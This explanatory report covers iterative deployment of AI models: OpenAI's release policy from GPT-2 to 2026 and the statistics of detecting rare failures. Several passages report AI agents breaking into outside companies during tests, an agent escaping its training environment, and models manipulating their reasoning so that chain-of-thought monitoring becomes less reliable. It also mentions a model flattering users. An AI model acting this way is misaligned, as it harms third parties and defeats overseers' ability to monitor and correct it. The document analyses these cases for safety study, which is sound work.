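# Iterative deployment: does releasing AI models in steps catch problems before the next generation?

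## What iterative deployment is and what it claims

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI systems and using experience with each one to guide the next. Its main advocate is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called it "one of the most important things we've figured out" in *Our principles*. The argument is that nobody in a laboratory can foresee everything that millions of people will do with a chatbot, so a company should release a modest one, watch what goes wrong, and build the next one with that knowledge.

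Staged release, a related term, means releasing one system in steps, either in progressively larger versions or to progressively larger groups of users. Companies often combine it with iterative deployment. But a staged release ends when everyone has the system, whereas iterative deployment is about what developers can learn from that system for its successor. For a lesson to last, developers have to build it into the successor, and where they can do so depends on how they make these systems.

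### How developers make and change a chat model

A chat model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts these weights in two phases.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers feed the network a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

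OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how post-training turns a base model into a finished one. Developers first train the base model on example answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts and the developers' scoring methods rate each response. These scores, called reward signals, are used to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and their relative weighting shapes how the finished model behaves. Adding one reasonable-looking signal can therefore upset the balance and produce behaviour that nobody intended.

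The developer then builds the trained model into a product. It places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation and may add filters that block harmful requests or answers. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The distinction matters for repairs because a company can edit a system prompt in minutes without changing the model's weights.

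Changing the weights takes longer. An update is a revised version of an existing model, made with new post-training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. A new generation is a new model from a new training run. Outsiders cannot always tell an update from a new generation, because developers publish little about how they train their most advanced models, and a higher version number does not show how much of the work was new.

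A developer can also roll back a model, returning users to an earlier version, without first understanding what went wrong. OpenAI used both quick remedies in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. It edited the system prompt, then rolled back the update.

### Public, limited and internal deployment

Deployment covers more than a public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or instead of public release. External deployment may be open to everyone or limited to chosen users.

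Limited release has become common for the strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, and intended to use the findings to inform the release of later Claude models. *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, and then to the public on July 9, 2026. The same model can be in limited and general release at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a single underlying model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted.

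Internal trials and public releases yield different evidence. A company's employees mostly use a model for their work, and they can report problems directly to the people who trained it. The public includes children, fraudsters and people in distress, who will ask for things no employee would think of. A small internal trial is easier to monitor and stop, but it will miss problems that only public use would reveal.

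In all of these cases the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can withdraw it. Open-weight models are different because anyone can download the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* points out that the developer cannot recall them afterwards. A repaired version reaches only those who choose to switch to it.

### The loop in six steps

Iterative deployment is a feedback loop, and each step needs something from the one before it.

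1. Release. People use the model. Their use produces conversations, ratings, complaints and, where the model can act on a computer, a trail of actions. There is far more of this than anyone can read.
2. Notice a failure. A user, a journalist, an employee or an automated monitor picks out behaviour that should not be there. What goes forward is a description of the failure, with examples.
3. Find its cause. Developers work out whether the fault comes from the pretraining text, the example answers, the reward signals, the system prompt or something else. Their diagnosis tells them which repairs could reach the fault at all.
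4. Repair it. They edit the system prompt, add a filter, roll back or train an update. If they check the result, they also learn which remedy worked.
5. Carry the lesson over. They turn the failure into a test for the next model, or change the next model's example answers or reward signals. This is carry-over, and it leaves the company with a result to look at before the next launch: the new model still does the bad thing, or it does not.
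6. Decide whether to go on. With such results in hand, the company releases the next model, restricts it, delays it or drops it. A release starts the loop again.

The last step matters little unless the company sometimes decides to stop, and OpenAI did so at least twice in 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. So the decision to stop can apply to training as well as release.

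OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case that went through most of the loop, involving a model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access, saw failures that its existing tests had not captured, and paused access. It built new tests from those failures, trained the model further, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. This is the company's account of its own success, and it covers only some weeks of renewed use. The case is a good example of fixing problems in one model, and the new tests may well serve for later models, but it only begins to show how lessons from one model carry over to the next.

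A company can skip steps and still have a working product. It can roll back a model without diagnosing the problem, or edit the system prompt, which may end the complaints and the pressure to do anything more. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a problem that had been only partly addressed. The new model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt of the claude.ai chat service largely dealt with the problem, and the company was still working on a fix in training "for future releases". Other products built on the same weights would not have the system prompt fix unless their makers wrote something similar.

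Use can also shape the next model outside the loop, even if nobody at the company notices a failure or decides anything. People publish what chat models write for them, and developers later collect it from the web as training text. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, whose training data included text that users had made with GPT-3 and thought worth sharing. The paper warns that users' choices about what to keep and share can act as a hidden reward signal that developers would find hard to control.

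### A failure that comes back

Suppose a company's chatbot, Model A, tells people who have missed a dose of medicine to take two the next time. After pharmacists complain, the company adds a line to the system prompt instructing the model to refer such questions to a pharmacist, and the complaints stop within a day. Nobody investigates why Model A gave the advice. An investigation would have shown that the reward signal favoured short, confident answers, such as "take two" over "it depends on the medicine".

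A year later the company trains Model B on newer text with the same reward signal. A different team writes the system prompt and drops a line whose purpose nobody remembers. Model B passes all the release tests because none of them asks about missed doses. In its first week, it tells a user who missed a dose to take two.

The company released the model, noticed the fault and repaired it, but never found the cause or carried any lessons over to the next model. A few dozen questions about missed doses in the release tests would have exposed the fault before launch, but would not have removed it. Changing the reward signal might have removed it.

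If Model B had answered correctly, that would not show that the loop had worked, since Model B might just have learned more pharmacology from its training text. A failure's absence from the next model is weak evidence that the developer learned from the earlier incident, unless someone can point to a test or a change in training that resulted from it.

### Three separate claims

Advocates of iterative deployment tend to present their reasons for it together. For instance, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists a better understanding of misuse and time for society to adapt in a single sentence. Advocates are making at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

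One claim is that gradual release lets society adapt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology and to regulate it. This could be true even if OpenAI never studied its users' conversations. The evidence would come mostly from schools, legislatures and security teams, and very little from training runs.

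Another claim is that developers learn things from use that they do not learn from tests. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Developers can therefore learn a lot from use, but the gap does not show that they could learn it only by releasing the model. Some failures reach the public only because the developer did not write an easy test. A failure that no reasonable test would have found is much better evidence for the claim.

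A further claim is that these lessons make the next model safer. For this to be true, the claim about learning from use must hold, and developers must also find the cause of a failure, apply the lesson before the next training run is too far along, and be right that the lesson still applies to a more capable system. "Safer" here should mean safer than the same model built without the experience of the earlier release, but nobody can observe that second model. The next model might also avoid every failure of the last one and still be more dangerous, because it can do more.

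The claims can call for different release schedules. Releases should come slowly if the goal is to give society time, but early and wide release looks better if the goal is to learn from use. A company that ships a new model every few weeks will collect a lot of feedback, but the public and its own trainers will have little time to act on it.

This report examines the claims that developers learn things from a model's use that they could not learn from tests, and that the next model is safer as a result. Whether society adapts is a separate question, although Altman's 2026 statement of the policy mostly emphasizes that and adds, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy". The safety argument depends most on the claim about the next model. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented deploying weaker systems as a way to have fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".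 That works only to the extent that lessons from weak systems hold for strong ones. OpenAI has been fairly careful on this point, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

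## How OpenAI's policy developed from GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps four years before it set out a general argument for releasing models this way. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs, but it had no chat interface and no training as an assistant. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in four sizes. At first the company published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the network's weights), and held back the three larger ones, the biggest of which had 1.5 billion.

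### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explained the decision to release GPT-2 in stages in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), published at the end of the process. They had feared that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so the danger would probably grow with size. OpenAI planned to publish a small version, study it, and use the findings to decide what to do with a bigger one.

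| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement and the first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the updated report |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, later described the aim of GPT-2's staged release as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to large language models. But OpenAI had trained all four versions before it published the first, so lessons from the smaller ones could not change how the largest was made. They could affect only whether OpenAI published it and what defences others built in the meantime.

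Four outside groups studied the models in partnership with OpenAI. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed machine-written news. GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article, and a person picked the three or four most readable results out of twenty. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real articles. Kreps and McCain then ran a larger test without the hand-picking. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. Many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

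Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on four collections of extremist writing. It quickly learned to write text consistent with each ideology. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning.

OpenAI also worked on detection, and by November it had a detector that could tell the largest version's writing from human writing with about 95% accuracy. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written that a detector in real use would probably need to reach 99.9% or better. Suppose a website checks a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would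 be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

The detection work also gave an early hint that lessons from weak systems may not fully hold for stronger ones. Detectors trained on the largest version's writing also worked well on the smaller versions, but those trained on a smaller version's writing did worse on the larger ones. OpenAI's simplest detector, in its hardest setting, scored 88% on the smallest model and 74% on the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Someone who had built a defence from the February release alone would have been badly prepared for the November release. OpenAI reduced this problem in May by publishing samples from all four versions, so outsiders could study the larger versions' writing without having the models.

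OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people with little technical understanding talking about misusing GPT-2. OpenAI attributed this talk to press attention, and it had declined by mid-May. OpenAI saw a few explicit plans but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They admitted that monitoring forums would not reveal what state-backed hackers and other skilled groups were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

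In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's results or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to release the largest one. Research found that readers believed the fake stories, extremists could adapt the model, and detectors fell short of OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI still published the largest version, citing the lack of visible misuse and the good uses people had found for the smaller versions, such as correcting grammar and completing code.

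By then OpenAI had little power to keep such a model out of circulation. It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the result. A serious case of misuse might have delayed the November release or led OpenAI to warn the likely targets, but withholding the model permanently would have protected very little. OpenAI also could not undo the release, because it had published the model's weights.

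Staged release has other weak points that GPT-2 did not expose. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, offered access on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after that access began. The Stanford researchers worried that early testers chosen by the company might keep quiet about bad results so as not to lose access, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead.

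### What two years of GPT-3 taught

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own computers. From June 2020 it gave developers access through an API, which let their software send text to the model and receive its answer. This arrangement let the company see how people used a model, cut off those who broke its rules, and change the model for everyone at once. OpenAI began with a private trial, reviewed what customers wanted to build, and limited how much they could generate.

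Eight OpenAI staff members, led by Miles Brundage, wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that they believed deployment had taught them far more than research alone could have. They had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with the coding model Codex, for malicious software, but the misuse they found was much more varied. They had stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3, some of them promoting dubious medical products and others role-playing racist fantasies.

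As a safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected misuse to resemble past propaganda campaigns, in which people wrote long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The team came to think that short posts, which could amplify misleading content, might be the greater risk.

OpenAI could have learned some of this without a wide release. The pilot on long answers involved only a small number of customers, and the company had already seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam in 2019. Brundage and his coauthors allowed for this, writing that they had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common. Testers in a laboratory can list many ways to abuse a model, but they can only guess how common each will be.

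The team also described lessons that it applied to later training. Existing academic tests did not reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to recognise erotic content, hate speech, violence and self-harm. It then used them to filter OpenAI's pretraining text, which changed what later models learned from. The team gave no before-and-after figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the filtering made any particular model.

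OpenAI also acknowledged that it had learned one lesson late. When it first worked on GPT-3, it thought of the model as an internal research project and filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. By the end of 2019 it had already documented biases in GPT-2's writing and knew that a model picks up unpleasant material from its training text, but it did not fully act on this until customers were using GPT-3.

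The change that customers liked best was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow users' intentions. Developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. According to OpenAI, it came from research on long-term alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), not from an incident.

### The general argument of 2023

In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI extended this practice into a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so any plan it made in isolation would probably be wrong too. It therefore wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It would deploy weaker systems first, while mistakes would do less harm, so that it would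 face fewer surprises when mistakes could do serious harm.

OpenAI openly assumed that dangerous systems would resemble the ones before them, describing the first AGI as one point along a continuum. But the same document warns that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and OpenAI thought developers might have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Critics soon disputed whether weak systems can give useful practice for strong ones.

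OpenAI also said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for example because releases were helping malicious people, disrupting the economy or speeding up an unsafe race. It did not say how it would measure the balance or who would decide that it had shifted. The race is an especially awkward reason to stop releasing models, because a company that stops is immediately at a disadvantage to competitors that continue.

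Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gave a shorter and more confident version. It called learning from real-world use "a critical component" of making AI systems safer over time, because "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The policy at this point still combined gradual public release with a long private period beforehand. OpenAI had spent more than six months working on GPT-4 between the end of training and release, and it expected that later models might need longer.

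*Our approach to AI safety* also contains one of OpenAI's clearest early claims that feedback on one model improved the next. ChatGPT's users could flag answers as incorrect, and OpenAI used those flags as a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the flags, since GPT-4 was more capable in general.

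OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If more than six months passed between training and release, training had ended by about September 2022, before ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Feedback from ChatGPT users therefore came too late for GPT-4's pretraining and could have affected the model only through later adjustments.

### The dispute over GPT-2's history

In March 2025, OpenAI gave a new account of the policy's origins in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could learn little about AGI directly from today's systems, and could only practice for it by treating those systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had approached GPT-2 this way.

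OpenAI now believed that AI progressed continuously, with each system a modest step beyond the last. It concluded that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and holding back a system like GPT-2 mostly delays that learning.

Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, objected in public, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage said that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of this depended on expecting AGI to come suddenly.

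The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. Solaiman and colleagues justified the delay by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation and online abuse, which people can worry about without expecting a sudden leap to AGI. The delay was also partly practice for later models, since OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow and that it hoped others would learn from its experience. But "100% consistent" goes a little too far. In 2025 OpenAI was stressing that lessons from one release should shape the making of the next model, which could not happen with GPT-2 because OpenAI had trained every size before the first release.

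It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was too cautious. Little misuse appeared in those nine months, which could mean that the danger was small or that the delay helped. But for most of that time the public did not have the versions best suited to misuse, and OpenAI may have missed some misuse because it could monitor only some places. The early replications suggest that the delay did not prevent much, because a determined group could have built its own version. Neither explanation shows that the decision was unreasonable in February 2019, when OpenAI did not know what would happen.

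Brundage cared about the history because of the rule people might take from it. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it acts, and otherwise should "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. The rule also fits badly with iterative deployment. A company releases a system partly because it does not know what will go wrong, so one would expect it to lack strong evidence of danger beforehand whether or not the system is dangerous.

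Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from anything it had deployed before, and Trager was not convinced by the company's case that each step would be small. If OpenAI makes a large jump, it can infer less about the new model from its experience with the last one, even if it studied the last one carefully.

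In 2025, OpenAI left room for exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools made by the AI instead of the AI itself. The last option would give the public some of the benefits, but OpenAI would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves in public use.

A year later, Altman gave another account in *Our principles*, writing that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" but that it led the company to discover iterative deployment. This account still treated the caution as a mistake, but it matched Brundage's view that the policy began with GPT-2.

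### Slowing down in 2026

By then OpenAI had begun to ask for more assurance before deployment, at least for its most powerful future systems. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that developers must be able to align and control a superintelligent system before they deploy it. A developer that follows this rule cannot learn how to control such a system by deploying it. For AI about as capable as existing systems, OpenAI still wanted wide use and few extra regulations. In April 2026, Altman added that there would probably be periods when developers had to solve serious safety problems together before going further.

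Such a period seemed to have arrived by September. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that Altman now expected companies like his to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up with the models' abilities.

Three days after that interview, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the technical reasons for concern in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He began by explaining that developers repeat a simple training step an enormous number of times and then study the resulting behaviour, rather than designing it directly. Large training runs are experiments whose outcomes sometimes surprise OpenAI, and the results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

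He thought the main difficulty was generalisation, meaning whether a model applies the values it learned in training to situations it did not meet there. A common method, rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning, works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. He gave the example of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They followed a rule against tricking people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

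Another method adds examples of good behavior to the model's pretraining text. Pachocki worries that later training on very hard goals can erode the effect, as the model learns to adapt decent-sounding thoughts to whatever achieves the goal. This matters for iterative deployment because a developer may find a failure, train against it and see it disappear, yet the next model may still behave badly in a situation that neither the old failure nor the new training covered.

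Pachocki argued that developers depend on observation to check their models because nobody has a good theory of generalisation. OpenAI's main tool for this is chain-of-thought monitoring. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company tries not to reward or punish what they write there, so that a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning, where OpenAI can read it.

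OpenAI's own tests showed that it could rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and have become much more capable when they write no reasoning at all. Pachocki did not think these problems were insurmountable. But if he is right about them, failures get harder to notice with each generation, while missing one does more harm.

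Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. He wanted the standards to become widely mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. In the essay, he hardly mentioned public release as a way to learn about safety. He discussed deployment mainly as a way to use strong models for defence, such as securing critical computer systems.

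Pachocki also gave the other side of the argument in the essay. He wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the field's best safety methods had come out of general AI progress. He said the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other people's AI. OpenAI was still steering its research towards AI that improves AI, which he saw as the only way to stay at the frontier. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, pointed out that the company published its account of that acceleration the same weekend.

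Altman said the new emphasis on safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). In October he said the world would have to accept some "bad things" from AI but should not accept catastrophic risks, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (2026). Iterative deployment needs some such distinction, because a company can learn only from harms that leave it and everyone else able to correct the mistake.

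### The DealBook defence and the proposal for limits

On November 18, Altman defended iterative deployment at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 relayed the newspaper's report in *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026). Altman described the break-ins by OpenAI's agents at several companies and in government systems as lessons along the way. He argued that the only known way to make the technology safe is to bring it into contact with reality.

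At the same event, he called for "more caution, not less caution", Katz (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He was talking about the race between companies that know little about what the others are doing.

The break-ins are a poor example of what OpenAI had meant by iterative deployment. In 2023 the company described releasing a system to a steadily growing group of people and learning from how they used it. The agents that entered Hugging Face were in an internal test. OpenAI did learn from the incident, but only because containment failed, and the affected companies had not agreed to take part. The incident is better evidence that internal testing can cause real harm than that public release is necessary.

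Twelve days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers agree on limits. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. One reason they gave for limits was that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

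*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a mechanism in which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds. Before passing one, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards in place. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman also cited OpenAI's own restraint in pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

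OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that came next, so a lower score is better. Developers can calculate it without releasing a model, as long as they agree on the test text and how to divide it into words. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model behaves well, so evidence for the safeguards would have to come from elsewhere.

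OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Pachocki, that ability was already shrinking in September, so the first threshold might be close. But Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

### What stayed constant and what changed

OpenAI has held since 2019 that society needs time to adjust to new AI systems, and since its experience with GPT-3 that research alone will not reveal how people misuse them. It has also largely reserved for itself the decision to stop. It said in 2019 that a partner's finding or a case of misuse might change its plans, in 2023 that a shift in the balance of benefits and harms might do so, and in 2025 that risks becoming unacceptable might. None of these statements includes a measurable limit. OpenAI keeps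 more formal criteria in its separate Preparedness Framework, which it can revise. The proposal of November 2026 differs in calling for limits that would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

With GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI worried about what people would do with a text generator, and it needed real users to find out. By 2026 it was at least as worried about what its models might do on their own. A model can break out of a test before it is released, so internal use is now both more dangerous than it was in 2019 and a more important source of evidence.

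OpenAI has also changed its mind about how much a developer should know before it goes ahead. In 2019 it held GPT-2 back while it looked for evidence of harm. In early 2025 it described that as a mistake and said that deployment helps safety. By late 2026 it wanted developers to demonstrate their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This is closer to its caution in 2019, but much more is now at stake. The new rule still depends on the old assumption that evidence from one generation of systems applies to the next, because all of a developer's evidence about its safeguards before it crosses a threshold comes from systems below that threshold.

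## How public use reveals failures that tests miss

OpenAI has argued since GPT-3 that it learns things from public use that it cannot learn from research. One reason is that the public has far more conversations with a chatbot than any developer can stage, so more failures occur. But the developer can learn from these failures only if someone notices them.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a particular way in a fraction p of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them all avoid this failure is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

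If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer who runs a million tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it. At 100 million conversations a day, the public will run into it about ten times a day. That volume is realistic for a large service. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025.

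| Failure rate | Chance of appearing in 1,000 tests | Chance of appearing in 1 million tests | Occurrences at 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Almost 100% | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1 every ten days |

Developers often want to know how common a failure could still be when their tests have found none. The usual approach is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. This bound is the rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives −np ≈ −3 when p is small, so p is about 3/n.

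Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out a risk of death above about 1 in 100, but not a lower one.

AI developers' safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A model that passes a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts without a failure could still fail 300 times in 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's content rules on harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies and its rules on self-harm in 3.7. A random sample of 1,000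 replies would have had a 47% chance of including a harassment violation and less than a 4% chance of including a self-harm violation.

Developers can find rare failures with fewer tests by choosing prompts that are likely to cause them. A thousand well-chosen prompts can reveal as much as millions of ordinary ones, provided the developer has guessed correctly which kinds of prompt cause failures. The rule of three only covers failures on the kind of prompt tested, so a million maths answers without a failure are no evidence about how a model treats someone in a crisis. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use, which makes a test with no failures harder to interpret.

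Public release therefore has its clearest advantage for failures that are both rare and unforeseen. A limited release would be enough to find many others. For example, a million GPT-5.4 replies would have contained about 37 failures on self-harm, and a company can collect a million replies without releasing a model to everyone.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Researchers have tried to learn more from small tests by asking the same question many times. A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses on the first attempt may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when asked each one once, and 74% harmfully at least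 once when asked each one 10,000 times. For another model, Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

Each prompt has its own probability of producing a bad answer. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so they could measure it on a small set of prompts and extrapolate to a larger one.

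Suppose the riskiest prompt among 100 produces a bad answer once in a million attempts (10^−6), and the riskiest among 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt among 10,000 will fail about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest among 100,000 about once in 60. The researchers did this more carefully. They converted each probability p to −log(−log p), which makes the pattern roughly a straight line, and fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

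Researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For misuse, such as getting instructions for making dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but such forecasts are much better than concluding from 900 refusals that the model is safe. The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts produces a bad answer when a user tries each once. If pᵢ is the chance that prompt i produces a bad answer, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

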